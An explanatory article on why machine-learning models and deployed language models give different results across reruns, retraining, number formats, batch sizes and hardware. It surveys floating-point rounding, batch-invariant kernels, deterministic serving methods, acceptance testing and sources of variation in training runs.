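# Reproducibility of machine-learning systems, and why retraining or online learning can change their behaviour unpredictably

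## What it means for two models to behave the same

Reproducibility in machine learning is the extent to which repeating a procedure gives the same result. The procedure can be as small as asking a chatbot one question or as large as training a model from scratch. Conventional software usually gives the same output for the same input until a programmer edits the code. Machine-learning systems are less dependable. The same training recipe can produce models that behave differently, one model can give two answers to the same question, and a company that retrains a tested model on new data gets a model it has not tested.

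*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a disease-detection model whose predictions change purely by chance when its training is rerun. Its accuracy may not change at all. Whether it is still "the same model" depends on which of at least four reasonable definitions of "the same" one uses.

### Basic terms

A model is a large mathematical function. Its code and its weights, which are numbers set by training, determine what it computes. A large language model has billions of weights. The training program usually starts with random weights. It runs a small batch of examples through the model, measures how wrong the outputs are, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats these steps many thousands of times. Chance affects training through the starting weights, the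 order of the batches and often, as Bhojanapalli and colleagues note, random alterations to the examples, such as flipping an image left to right.

The program draws its "random" numbers from a pseudo-random generator, a fixed algorithm whose output only looks random, and the seed is the number that starts it. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents vary from run to run, point out that the same seed gives the same stream of numbers only if the program uses the same draws in the same order. If a programmer adds one step that uses a random number, every later choice can change even though the seed is the same.

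A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one moment of training. A product name is a poor substitute because it can cover several checkpoints. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a practitioner's book on measuring language models, Verma (2026) asks for the exact revision and treats a compressed copy, whose weights have been rounded to save memory, as a separate model to test. Fine-tuning trains an existing checkpoint further, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. This changes the weights, so it produces a new checkpoint even when the intended adjustment is slight.

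Inference is the use of a model after training, with its weights fixed. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Separate code, called the decoder, then picks a token. Hydari and Iqbal use a toy customer-support assistant with four possible next steps: look up the order (probability 64%), escalate the case (20%), ask a question (14%) or deny the request (2%). A greedy decoder always picks the most likely step, so it looks up the order. A sampling decoder picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, so about one time in three it does something else, even though the model is unchanged.

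Validation means testing a finished model on data not used in its training, to decide whether it is fit for its purpose. Practitioners also use the term "validation set" more narrowly, for data that helps them choose between settings during development. Scores on that set tend to overstate the model's performance, because the developers picked the settings that did well on it.

### Four standards of sameness

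The strictest standard requires the two models' outputs to match bit for bit. *RobustModelMaker* (2026) describes a software framework for scientific machine learning whose test suite runs the whole pipeline twice with the same seed and fails if any score differs by even one bit. A companion test changes the seed and checks that the outputs change too, since a program that returned a stored result would otherwise pass. Engineers need bitwise repeatability when they track down a bug or reconstruct an incident, because an almost identical run may not reproduce the fault.

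Bitwise reproducibility is a property of one run. A training script may produce the same bits every time it runs with a given seed, yet two different seeds may produce models whose accuracy differs by several points. If a researcher reports only the better model, the result is repeatable but misleading.

Research claims more often rest on a looser standard, the same average score within noise. If a classifier gets 90% of 1,000 test images right, its score on another 1,000 images of the same kind would differ slightly by chance. The standard error, the usual measure of this variation, is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. If a retrained model scores 91% on a fresh sample of that size, the gap is well within what chance produces. Verma calls this level statistical reproducibility and requires the experimenter to declare the acceptable interval, without which any gap could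 be dismissed as noise.

A model's average accuracy doesn't show which items it gets right. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of two classifiers with accuracies of 90% and 91% on the same items. If the better one keeps every correct answer of the other and adds a few more, the two differ on 1% of the items. If their errors fall on entirely different items, they differ on 19%. In a group of 1,000 patients, the second case would mean 100 errors by one model and 90 errors, on other patients, by its successor, so an update that raised accuracy by one point would change the diagnosis of 190 people.

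So a hospital may reasonably ask for the same answer on each input. The share of test items on which two models give different answers is their disagreement rate. Much of the literature calls it churn, a name that *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) traces to a 2016 paper by Cormier and colleagues. Bhojanapalli and colleagues prove that the rate cannot exceed the sum of the two models' error rates, because two models that are both right about an item agree on it. The rate also cannot fall below the difference between the error rates. Two models with 90% accuracy each may disagree on no items or on as many as one in five, so finding their disagreement rate requires comparing their answers item by item.

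To compare models that write text, evaluators must first decide what counts as the same answer. "Your parcel left on Tuesday" and "We shipped it on Tuesday" use mostly different words but tell the customer the same thing. Verma's category of task-level reproducibility allows the wording to change as long as correctness, safety or some other declared outcome stays within a threshold. This rule suits many products, but it is weaker than requiring agreement on each input, because a threshold on the total allows individual answers to change from right to wrong if enough others improve.

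Two models can agree on every tested input and still behave differently on others. Suppose that two models read chest X-rays and give the same diagnosis for every image in a test set from one hospital. One relies on the appearance of the lungs, while the other relies partly on a mark that the hospital's portable scanner leaves on its films, which is more common among sicker patients. At a hospital with different scanners, their diagnoses will differ, and comparing them on the original images could not have revealed this. The second hospital needs the models to behave the same on inputs that nobody tested. Researchers call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that perform equally well on the held-out data but differ elsewhere.

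Even on familiar kinds of input, a test checks only a sample. If two models agree on all 1,000 items drawn at random, their true disagreement rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. A service with a million requests a day could then give up to 3,000 changed answers daily. This calculation does not apply to unfamiliar kinds of input, and testing more inputs of the familiar kind does not help. Testing every input is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of twenty tokens, as Hydari and Iqbal calculate.

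Two models are guaranteed to behave the same on untested inputs in one case, when they have the same weights and perform exactly the same computation. Having the same weights is often close enough in practice, but it isn't a guarantee, because computers round when they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result.

### Why the order of additions matters

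A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, but there are infinitely many real numbers, so it must often round the result of a calculation. *What Every Computer Scientist Should Know About Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Goldberg, 1991), the standard introduction to the subject, starts from this problem. Floating-point numbers, the usual format, have a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that places the decimal point. The format can represent very large and very small numbers, but a single floating-point number cannot hold both a large value and a small correction to it.

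*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, illustrates the effect by adding 1230 and 23.4 in decimal with three significant digits. Each number fits in three digits, but the exact sum, 1253.4, needs five, so the machine stores 1250 and loses the remaining 3.4.

Adding a third number, 4, to the stored 1250 gives an exact sum of 1254, which rounds to 1250 again, so the 4 has no effect. If 23.4 and 4 are added first, they give 27.4, which needs no rounding. Adding that to 1230 gives 1257.4, which rounds to 1260. The same three numbers can therefore give 1250 or 1260 depending on how they are grouped, even though every step in both calculations follows the rules.

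Real machines carry more digits, about sixteen decimal ones in the common 64-bit format, and the same thing happens at a greater distance. Thinking Machines gives this pair, in which 1e20 stands for a 1 followed by twenty zeros:

- (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 gives 0
- 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) gives 0.1

In the upper line, the machine would need twenty-two digits to hold the sum of 0.1 and 1e20, so it drops the 0.1 and the subtraction gives 0. In the lower line, the two huge numbers cancel first, so the result is 0.1. Swapping the two numbers in a single addition does not change the result, as Goldberg notes, but regrouping a sum can, and a long sum can be regrouped in many ways. Thinking Machines added eight numbers whose exact total is zero in 10,000 shuffled orders and got 102 different totals, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of zero.

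These differences are not random. Goldberg explains that two machines that follow the IEEE standard for floating-point arithmetic return the same bits for the same basic operation, and Thinking Machines reports that a graphics processor (GPU, the kind of chip that runs most large models) gives bitwise identical results when it repeats a matrix multiplication on the same data. Results differ only when something changes the order of the additions. A newer software library may split a long sum into different pieces, a compiler may rearrange an expression as if ordinary algebra applied, or a server may process a request together with a different number of other requests.

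A discrepancy in the last digit usually has no visible effect. In the customer-support example, looking up the order has a raw score of 2.5 and the runner-up has 1.35, a gap too large for rounding to close. But if two tokens have almost equal scores, Hydari and Iqbal explain, a tiny numerical change can reverse their order, and even a greedy decoder then picks the other one. The model computes the next scores from text that includes that token, so the rest of the answer can diverge, and an assistant that acts on its answers may take a different action. Small differences can also carry forward in training, because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) describes the sensitivity of training and inference to such rounding as sometimes extreme.

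### What a validation result is evidence about

A supplier might advertise to a hospital that its model finds 94% of fractures. The full claim might be that one checkpoint, run with one version of the software on one type of chip, found 94% of the fractures in 2,000 images from two named hospitals. This result is evidence about those weights, on that software and hardware, for one distribution of inputs (the mixture of cases and how often each kind occurs). Verma calls such a result a "conditional measurement". For language models, the conditions also include the prompt and the scoring method.

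People are often right to extend results beyond the conditions in which they were tested. For example, a model that performed well on 2,000 images will probably perform well on the next 2,000 from the same scanners. But this is an assumption, and four kinds of change can undermine it after validation.

A model's weights can change when developers retrain or fine-tune it, when a supplier replaces the checkpoint but keeps the product name, or when the system uses online learning and adjusts its weights from the data it receives in use.

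A model's numerical results can change even when its weights do not. According to PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), part of the documentation for a widely used machine-learning library, complete reproducibility is not guaranteed across releases or platforms, and results may differ between a GPU and a CPU even with identical seeds. The size of the effect varies widely. *Reconstructing Subnational Labor Indicators in Colombia* (2025) describes a statistical pipeline, built partly on machine learning, whose output files are byte-for-byte identical as long as the software environment stays locked. Routine updates to numerical libraries changed the estimates by at most 0.01 persons, a harmless rounding difference, but a routine update to the library that builds the decision-tree models changed one regional estimate of the working-age population by up to 38,900 people. The project now treats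 a change of the tree library as a change of method.

A deployed language model's prompt and tools can change even when the user types the same words. Along with the user's question, the model receives standing instructions, earlier conversation, retrieved documents and descriptions of the tools it may call, and an edit to any of these changes its input. Tools also return live information, and Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the random seed cannot keep a web page or a database row as it was on the day of the test.

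The incoming data can also change while the system stays exactly as validated, for example when the hospital buys a new scanner or starts to admit children. This is called distribution shift, and it is the hardest of these changes to notice from the engineering side. Comparing the weight files will reveal a new checkpoint, rerunning stored inputs will reveal altered numerics, and a log of the full prompts will reveal an edited instruction, but these checks can all pass when the data has shifted. The hospital will learn of the shift only if somebody monitors the inputs or checks the diagnoses against what later proved to be true.

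## Getting the same answer twice from a deployed model

If a deployed language model gives different answers to the same prompt, it makes sense to start with the cause that is easiest to rule out. This is random sampling, because a single setting controls it. The next things to check are the weights and the number format, then the number of other requests the server was handling, and finally the hardware and software libraries.

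### Random sampling

A decoder's randomness depends on its temperature, the number it divides each token's score by before converting the scores to probabilities. High temperatures make the probabilities more equal, and low ones shift probability towards the highest-scoring token. Division by zero is undefined, so "temperature 0" conventionally means greedy decoding.

A decoder that samples can also give the same answer twice if it uses the same random numbers each time. If the whole server shares one seed, all requests draw from the same stream, and the numbers each request gets depend on which others are running. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models, solves this problem. SGLang computes random noise from each request's own seed, adds it to the token scores and picks the token with the highest total, so the same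 scores and seed always produce the same token. The noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which ensures that this procedure selects each token with exactly the probability the model gave it.

The engineer should also check that the model received the same tokens both times, because the prompt template can add text that the user didn't type. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, found that the standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. When their tests ran over two calendar days, the change of date alone made outputs appear to diverge for up to 37.6% of prompts between GPUs that otherwise agreed.

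Even at temperature 0 with identical tokens, the answers can differ, because rounding can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. Cooper and colleagues measured the gap between the two most likely tokens at 2.6 million positions in the output of three models. The gap was below 0.1 at about 1% of positions, so the top token there was at most about 10% more likely than the runner-up. At that rate, an answer of a thousand tokens would contain about ten such gaps. The gap was below 0.001 at roughly one position in 10,000.

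### Weights and number formats

The next step is to confirm that both requests reached the same checkpoint. An engineer who runs the model can compare the weight files, but a customer of a hosted service has to rely on what the provider discloses. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, note that OpenAI lets customers set a seed and returns a "system fingerprint" that helps them track changes on the company's side, but promises only that outputs will be mostly consistent.

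Two copies of a service can also load the same weights in different number formats. Large models commonly run in one of two 16-bit formats, BF16 or FP16. BF16 uses eight bits for the exponent and seven for the fraction, while FP16 uses five and ten, so BF16 covers a wider range of values but rounds more coarsely. The choice of format may depend on a library's default or on the operator.

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the same models on the same prompts and the same GPU, with greedy decoding, and changed only the numerical format. Across six models and three mathematics and programming benchmarks, between 49% and 100% of prompts produced different text. Each format gave identical output when rerun, so an engineer who tested only one format would have found nothing wrong.

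Two formats can give similar average scores even when the model gets different problems right in each. Qwen2.5-3B, for example, answered 27 of 100 mathematics problems correctly in BF16 and 28 in FP16. Nine were correct only in BF16 and ten only in FP16, so the format changed whether the answer was right on 19 problems. For Llama 3.2 3B, a stronger model, this happened on only 2% of the problems. Du and colleagues do not claim a general relation between accuracy and stability from these two cases.

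They again attribute the divergence to near-ties between the two best tokens. The gap between those tokens predicted whether the outputs would split, while the size of the rounding error did not, because errors built up through the model's layers on every prompt, including those where the formats agreed. In TinyLlama, a small model, the median gap was about 0.00001 where the outputs split and 5.9 at comparable positions where they did not. At 30 of the 59 splits, the two tokens were exactly tied in BF16.

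This suggested having the server recompute the model's last operation, which produces the token scores, in the 32-bit format FP32 whenever the gap falls below 0.001, as it did at about 1% of steps. Exact agreement between BF16 and FP16 rose from 41% to 63% of the mathematics prompts, and responses took less than 4% longer. Recomputing at every step was slower and did slightly worse (60%), because it also changed choices on which the formats had agreed. Recomputing the last operation cannot help when the internal values have already diverged before it. It had no benefit once the server processed eight or more requests together, which is normal in a busy service. Running everything in FP32 gave 100% agreement but used about twice the memory.

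### Batch size

A GPU has to read the model's weights from memory to produce each token, but it can use one read for many requests, so servers group simultaneous requests into a batch. The batch size depends on how many people are using the service, which no user can see or control.

If a server receives exactly the same batch twice, it computes exactly the same bits. People often attribute varying answers to the GPU's parallelism. Thousands of calculations run at once, and if each adds its result to a shared total as it finishes, the order of addition changes from run to run. In a September 2025 essay, Thinking Machines accepts that some GPU programs work this way but rejects this as the cause of a deployed model's varying answers, because the forward pass, the calculation that leads from a prompt to the next token's scores, normally contains no additions of this kind.

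However, a server rarely processes a user's request in the same batch twice. GPUs perform each operation with a small program called a kernel, and fast kernels divide the work differently for different batch sizes. Thinking Machines multiplied one row of numbers by a matrix, then multiplied 2,048 rows, including the first, by the same matrix. The first row's result should mathematically be the same both times, but on the GPU the two results differed by up to 1,669, in an example that added products as large as a million. The discrepancy was the same every time the script ran. The server is therefore deterministic from the operator's point of view, but a user's output can vary because the batch size changes with traffic.

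The remedy is batch invariance, which means that the number of requests a server processes together does not affect the numerical result for any one of them. The contents of the other requests already have no effect. Most operations in a model meet this condition because they treat each number separately. Thinking Machines had to rewrite the three that add up long lists of numbers.

Normalisation is the simplest operation to make batch-invariant. It rescales the list of numbers that represents a token, and must first add up their squares. With a large batch, each GPU core handles whole lists. With a small batch there are fewer lists than cores, so a fast kernel divides each list among several cores, which changes the order of addition. The batch-invariant version never divides a list. This leaves some cores idle when traffic is light, but small batches finish quickly anyway.

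Matrix multiplication raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. The kernel cuts the output into rectangular tiles and gives each core one tile. A 1,024 by 1,024 output cut into 128 by 128 tiles makes 64 tiles, too few to keep a modern GPU busy. A fast library then splits each sum across cores, or switches to a hardware instruction that adds in a different order. Thinking Machines uses one fixed arrangement for every size and reports that this is about 20% slower than Nvidia's standard library. Gond and colleagues measured a 63% loss of speed with the same kernels on a layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They attribute the loss to split sums and newer hardware features, which Nvidia's library uses and the batch-invariant kernels do not.

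A model uses attention to draw on earlier tokens when it computes the next one. The server caches the intermediate results for those earlier tokens, and attention adds contributions from all of them. The order of addition can change even with a single user, because a server may process a long prompt all at once or in several parts. Suppose the kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, with 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. If it handles the two groups separately, it needs three blocks for the first and two for the second, but it would need only four blocks if it handled all 128 tokens together. Thinking Machines avoids this discrepancy by writing the new tokens into the cache before attention begins, so that the kernel always processes one continuous list.

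A long cache also has to be divided among cores, or most of the GPU would sit idle while a few cores worked through it. A standard kernel sets the number of pieces according to how many are needed to keep the GPU busy. It might split 1,000 cached tokens into four pieces of 250, or into two of 500 on a busier server. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of each piece instead. If that size is 256 tokens, it always splits 1,000 tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, whatever else is running.

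Thinking Machines tested the result with Qwen3-235B, a large open model. It requested 1,000 completions of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature 0, each 1,000 tokens long. With ordinary kernels, the server returned 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City". With the batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical. Fixing the order of addition was therefore enough to remove the variation in this case, but the test used only one prompt and one model, so it doesn't measure how often other prompts would diverge.

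Making the output deterministic slowed the system down. A smaller model on one GPU took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention kernel. Thinking Machines attributes much of the remaining delay to unoptimised software.

### Determinism for some requests only

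Batch-invariant kernels slow down every request in a batch, even though most users of a busy service do not need bit-identical outputs. In SGLang's deterministic mode, Gond and colleagues measured a total of 931 tokens a second for eleven ordinary requests, which fell to 415 when one of the eleven needed a repeatable answer.

Gond and colleagues' alternative, LLM-42, generates a draft with the fast kernels and then checks it. This works for two reasons. First, the fast kernels nearly always produce the same token whether or not the system is under load. When Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests alone and again under load, the two versions typically agreed for hundreds of tokens before the first mismatch, but soon after it they had almost nothing in common. Second, most kernels add numbers in the same order whenever the batch has the same shape, so a check that always processes the same number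 of tokens always gives the same result.

Suppose an answer so far ends in a verified token and the fast kernels have proposed three more. The checker runs all four tokens through the model at once and computes what should follow each of them. If the three proposals match, the server accepts them, along with a fourth new token from the checker. If only the first proposal matches, the server keeps it, replaces the second with the checker's token, discards the third and resumes from there. The server also replaces the cached results from the fast run with the checker's own, since rounding differences in the cache could otherwise affect later tokens. Each check yields at least one new token, so the process cannot stall.

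Checking is fast because the model can process many known tokens in parallel, whereas it must generate new ones in sequence. With one deterministic request among eleven, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens a second, against 931 with no guarantee of determinism. One mismatch forces the server to redo everything after it, so longer drafts between checks lead to more repeated work. The extra work was 7% with drafts of 32 tokens and 46% with drafts of 256. LLM-42 therefore checks short drafts from several requests together.

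When every request in the test needed determinism, LLM-42 still had higher throughput than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight workloads and was 6% slower in the other. The prototype has drawbacks that would matter in a chat service. Each check briefly halts all requests, including those that don't need determinism, and the server cannot reuse its cache from one turn of a conversation to the next. Gond and colleagues measured speed on only one model, with 8 billion weights. Cooper and colleagues point out that the method also gives repeatable answers only on one type of GPU.

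### Hardware and libraries

An engineer who has fixed the sampling, the weights, the format and the effect of batch size can expect the same answer from the same machine, but a different machine may give a different answer. Libraries choose their kernels to suit the chip, and the specialised circuits that GPUs use for matrix multiplication round in undocumented ways that differ between generations. When several GPUs share one model, each computes part of a sum and they then combine the parts, so moving from two GPUs to four regroups the additions and can also change the answer.

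Yuan and colleagues studied these effects in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). According to a summary by Cooper and colleagues, Yuan's team ran models with greedy decoding in BF16 under twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, varied by up to 9%, or about three of its 30 problems, and the length of the answers varied by up to 9,000 tokens. For models that reason at length before they answer, the text differed between setups on practically every problem, usually starting within the first hundred tokens.

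Yuan and colleagues proposed LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 but converts them to FP32 for every calculation. It reduced divergence to below 3.4% of problems and used 34% less memory than a model held entirely in FP32. LayerCast reduces rounding differences but does not remove them, because each type of GPU still adds numbers in a different order. Cooper and colleagues found that the number of near-ties within a given gap falls roughly in proportion to the gap, so rounding ten times more finely leaves about a tenth of the flips. Only exact agreement would remove them all.

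Cooper and colleagues designed their own system, ReproFuse, to give exactly the same results in the matrix multiplications that make up most of the work. It avoids the specialised circuits and uses only the basic multiply-and-add instruction, whose result the IEEE standard fixes to the last bit. It also decides how to arrange the computation from the size of the matrices alone, instead of using the usual autotuning, which times several kernels on the local machine and keeps the fastest. When Cooper and colleagues ran such a search on three types of GPU, it picked the same arrangement on all three for only three of nine matrix shapes. When they repeated the search, the choice for one shape changed on one of the machines.

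ReproFuse's matrix multiplications gave the same bits on three generations of Nvidia GPU in all seven test cases, while LayerCast's differed between GPUs in every case. The comparison of whole answers covered three models and four benchmarks. With ordinary BF16, between 31% and 100% of problems produced different text on at least two types of GPU. LayerCast reduced this to 0.51% or less, and ReproFuse reduced it to zero in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark. In the twelfth, a single problem diverged at an exact tie, which Cooper and colleagues traced to the attention kernel, a component ReproFuse does not change.

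ReproFuse ran between 1.17 and 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast because it reads the weights from memory in their 16-bit form. But it doesn't use the circuits that make recent GPUs fast at ordinary 16-bit work, so the comparison with LayerCast makes it look better than it is. Every test used a single Nvidia GPU and the same library versions. Getting the same results on chips from different makers remains an open problem. A library update can also introduce a new kernel on any chip, so engineers usually pin the library version along with the weights.

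### Training a model to avoid near-ties

All these methods change how a server runs a model. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, tried changing the model instead, so that fewer of its choices are close. They first measured how much batching disturbs the gap between the two best tokens, and took the value *Q* that 99.9% of the disturbances stay below. Then they fine-tuned the model with an extra penalty added to the usual training error:

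penalty = max(0, *m* − gap), with *m* = 2*Q*

The penalty is zero when the favourite leads by more than *m*, and it grows as the lead shrinks below *m*. The factor of two allows for the worst case, in which rounding lowers the favourite's score by *Q* and raises the runner-up's by the same amount.

On mathematics problems, a model with half a billion weights made 128 token flips after this training, compared with 197 after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. The share of answers that changed with batch size fell from 53.8% to 38.1%. Accuracy also fell, from 35.9% to 33.1%. A weaker penalty reduced accuracy less but prevented fewer flips. The benefit did not extend to programming problems.

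The method also doesn't guarantee anything about a given answer. Training made near-ties rarer, but the hardware disturbance stayed just as large, and the remaining flips occurred at the same typical gap. A server that checks risky steps would therefore still need the same threshold. A team that has already validated its model would have to revalidate it after the training. The method may suit someone who is about to fine-tune a model anyway and wants fewer divergences without slowing serving.

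### Faults in the serving system

Rounding differences are small and usually have little effect on the quality of the answers. Mistakes in the serving system can degrade them more, even when the weights stay the same. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, September 2025) describes three overlapping faults that degraded the answers of the company's Claude models during August and early September.

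The first was a routing error. From 5 August, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer prompts. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first, but a routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Routing was "sticky", so a user who had one request sent to the wrong servers was likely to have the next sent there too. Some customers therefore got poor answers repeatedly while others got none.

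The second fault came from a misconfiguration on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so users who wrote in English sometimes found Thai or Chinese characters in the reply.

The third fault involved both number formats and batch size. The TPU servers used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens quickly. The compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, ran some steps at a higher precision than others, so two parts of the program could identify different tokens as the most probable. Anthropic had added a workaround for this months earlier. Its engineers removed the workaround when they believed they had fixed the cause, and this exposed a deeper bug in the approximate method, which returned wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Anthropic then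 switched to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient.

The company's routine evaluations had missed the degradation users were reporting, and the reports were hard to interpret because symptoms varied across hardware. An engineer who suspects that the model has changed should therefore also check which servers handled the affected requests.

### The case against determinism

Joshi and colleagues argue against making a language model always return the same answer, because the model defines a probability for every possible answer and returning only one hides the rest. They report that tests using a single deterministic answer underestimate both what models can do and how easily they fail, and may never reveal dangerous answers that are rare under sampling. They would prefer engineers to aim for a stable distribution of answers, or for answers whose meaning is stable.

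Testing a model only at temperature 0 (greedy decoding) can miss harmful answers that it gives when sampling. If a model gives a harmful answer to some prompt in one of every hundred samples, greedy decoding will most likely never produce it. An evaluator who draws 300 samples has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

A server with repeatable arithmetic can still sample its answers instead of using greedy decoding. If each request has its own seed, an evaluator can draw 300 different answers from a deterministic server and later reproduce the 212th exactly, to find out why it was harmful. Joshi and colleagues themselves call bitwise determinism extremely valuable for debugging, regression tests and some audits. A service can also offer it on request, as LLM-42 does, without changing how it handles other requests.

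Variation from batching is a poor substitute for sampling. In the Feynman test, the 8 completions that said "New York City" reflected how often the server's load tipped a near-tie, not the probability the model gave those words. Uncontrolled rounding can even disturb the distribution that Joshi and colleagues want to study. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran each of ten test questions 50 times in every setting, batched with other questions chosen at random, and recorded the token probabilities. They covered four models, four types of accelerator and batches of 2 to 16. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 hardly moved, but those between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably.

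The same rounding error matters most where the model is undecided, because of how scores are converted to probabilities. When two tokens compete and the favourite has probability *p*, a small change *d* in the gap between their scores changes *p* by about *p*(1 − *p*)*d*. That is 0.25*d* when *p* is 0.5 and only 0.01*d* when *p* is 0.99. Where the model is undecided, the error also affects the odds of sampled answers.

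### An acceptance test

An engineer can test a server's repeatability before relying on it. The test should start with a control, in which each input runs twice on its own. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty did this before running their inputs in a batch, and discarded no differences as noise. If the two solitary runs differ, the cause is something other than batch size, such as a live date in the prompt or a changing seed, and the engineer should find it before testing under load.

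The answers compared in a test should be as long as those in real use. In the Feynman test, comparing only the first 100 tokens would have found no difference, however many times the test was repeated. Comparing the first 103 tokens would have required about 375 repeats for a 95% chance of catching the rarer continuation. Over all 1,000 tokens, two completions picked at random would have differed more than nine times out of ten.

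Engineers should choose the test load as carefully as the text length. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that some combinations of text length and batch size are batch-invariant by accident. One small model showed no disturbance with texts of 512 tokens in batches of 8, 16 or 32. With texts of 384 tokens it was undisturbed in batches of 32, but in batches of 8 or 16 rounding changed the gap at more than half of the steps. In another experiment, batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave identical statistics, which suggests that the library added numbers in the same order for all three. A test that went no lower than 16 would have exercised only one path through the software. Engineers should therefore vary the prompt length, step the load from a single request up to the server's maximum, and include a period of traffic that fluctuates as it would on an ordinary day.

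The number of different prompts matters more than the number of repeats, because near-ties occur only on particular prompts. A reasonable plan is to sample 300 prompts at random from real use and send each one 20 times under varying load. If every prompt gives 20 identical answers, the engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of prompts from the same source would fail the same test. This limit comes from the usual rule for zero failures, three divided by the number of prompts, so extra repeats of the same prompts do not lower it.

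A second group of prompts can target rare flips. Fu and colleagues suggest that the token probabilities from a single run may be enough to estimate how sensitive an answer is. The engineer can pick the twenty or so prompts whose answers contain the smallest probability gaps between the top two candidate tokens, and send each prompt 1,000 times. These prompts are the most likely to expose a kernel that is not batch-invariant, but because they are not a random selection, their failure rate does not estimate the rate for ordinary traffic.

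A customer of a hosted service cannot set the batch size. The best approach is to spread requests across busy and quiet hours on several days and record any fingerprint the provider returns. Using more than one account or region also helps, because sticky routing, as in Anthropic's first fault, can send all of one customer's requests to the same servers.

Passing the test is evidence that the server repeats its answers for the mix of prompts, loads, machines and library versions tested. A server with the wrong checkpoint could still pass by returning the same wrong answer 6,000 times. To detect this, the engineer can save the answers from a trusted run and compare new answers against them. This comparison is also a quick check to repeat after every change of library or GPU.

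## Repeating a training run

Each training step starts from the previous step's weights, so a rounding difference can carry forward through a whole run. To repeat a run, an engineer therefore has to control everything that matters for repeating a model's answer, and several other things, throughout a run that may last weeks.

### Where the variation comes from

Two runs can start to differ at any stage of a training step. Each step begins with a forward pass over a batch of examples. A backward pass then works back from the error through the model's layers to compute the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how much the error would change if that weight changed slightly. In a large run, many GPUs each process part of the batch, so the system has to add their gradients together. Finally, the optimizer uses the gradients to update the weights.

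| Source of variation | Control | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | A seed | Another type of chip draws other numbers from the same seed |
| Order of the data | A seed, and an order that ignores the number of GPUs | Many data loaders deal out examples by GPU, so a new GPU count means new batches |
| Augmentation (random changes to the examples) | A seed | An extra random draw shifts all later ones |
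| Dropout (switching off random parts of the model at each step) | A seed | The draws may depend on how the GPU divides its work |
| Unordered additions in the backward pass | Deterministic kernels | Some operations have no deterministic kernel |
| Adding gradients across GPUs | A fixed order of addition | The order may change with the layout of the cluster |
| Number and type of GPUs | The same machines, or arithmetic designed to agree across machines | Ordinary kernels round differently on each type |
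| Library versions | Pinned versions | A driver or compiler outside the pinned set |
| Restarts | Saving the full state, not only the weights | A lost place in the data or a reset random generator |

Random seeds are relatively easy to control on a single type of machine. In *Engineering the Neural Automatic Passenger Counter*, Jahn and Siebert (2022) trained networks to count bus and train passengers, using one seed for the initial weights and another for both data order and dropout. With deterministic GPU training, they could change either seed while keeping everything else the same.

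Repeating a run on different hardware is harder. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that the company Gensyn trained so that outsiders could recompute any step exactly, even on another type of chip. A CPU, an Nvidia GPU and an Apple GPU produce three different random sequences from the same seed, so Gensyn used a counter-based generator, which computes the random number at position *i* directly from the seed and *i*. That number does not depend on which core computes it or how many cores share the work.

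Gensyn also fixed the order of the training text before dividing it among GPUs. The seed and the list of source files determine a single sequence of numbered pieces of 4,097 tokens each. With *R* GPUs, GPU number *r* takes the pieces whose number leaves remainder *r* when divided by *R*. If the cluster shrinks from 48 GPUs to 24, each GPU takes twice as many pieces per step, but the step still uses the same text.

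Setting a random seed does not fix the order of atomic adds, in which each GPU core adds to a shared total as soon as it finishes. The forward pass normally avoids them, but according to Thinking Machines, the backward pass of attention is the one common language-model operation that is significantly slower without them. In *DASH*, Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the same attention backward pass ten times on the same data. The largest deviation in the gradient averaged about 0.0005 when each token could draw only on earlier ones, as in most language models, and it was zero with a deterministic kernel.

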